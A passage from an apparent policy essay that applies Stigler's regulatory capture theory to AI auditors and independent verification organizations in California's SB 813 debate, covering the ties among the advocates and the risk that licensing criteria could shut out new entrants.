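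Much of the campaign for IVOs fits this account. Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators in 2019 and helped advise California on licensing IVOs in 2026. SB 813 lost its certificates, its presumption of reasonable care and its commission, but every version kept the credentialed private assessor. Eticas, which sells audits, stood to gain customers. The people involved also form a small circle. Conrad Stosz co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53. He heads governance at Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Another co-author, Tino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

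The testers themselves look less like a constituency that lives off its instrument. One would expect such a group to exaggerate what the instrument can do, but Saurous volunteered evidence of pressure on evaluators to a legislature that was deciding whether to rely on evaluators. METR and Apollo began with beliefs about catastrophic risk and used testing to act on them. In this respect they look more like members of an ordinary coalition.

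George Stigler's theory is hard to apply to AI auditors, because they had almost no industry to protect. Their customers will mostly appear after a law requires audits. Accountants are an exception, since they already had a profession and a regulator. Amendments in July would have given them a seat on the SB 813 commission, and AB 1405 exempted them from some of its independence rules.

Stigler's theory may explain AI auditors' behaviour better once they have a credential to protect. A main example in his 1971 article is occupational licensing, which lets people already in a trade keep newcomers out. SB 813 requires the agency to consult AI auditors and IVOs as it writes and revises its criteria, so established firms will be able to influence who can compete with them. If the first criteria, due by May 1, 2027, require years of frontier audit experience, hardly anyone outside a few existing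 groups will qualify.
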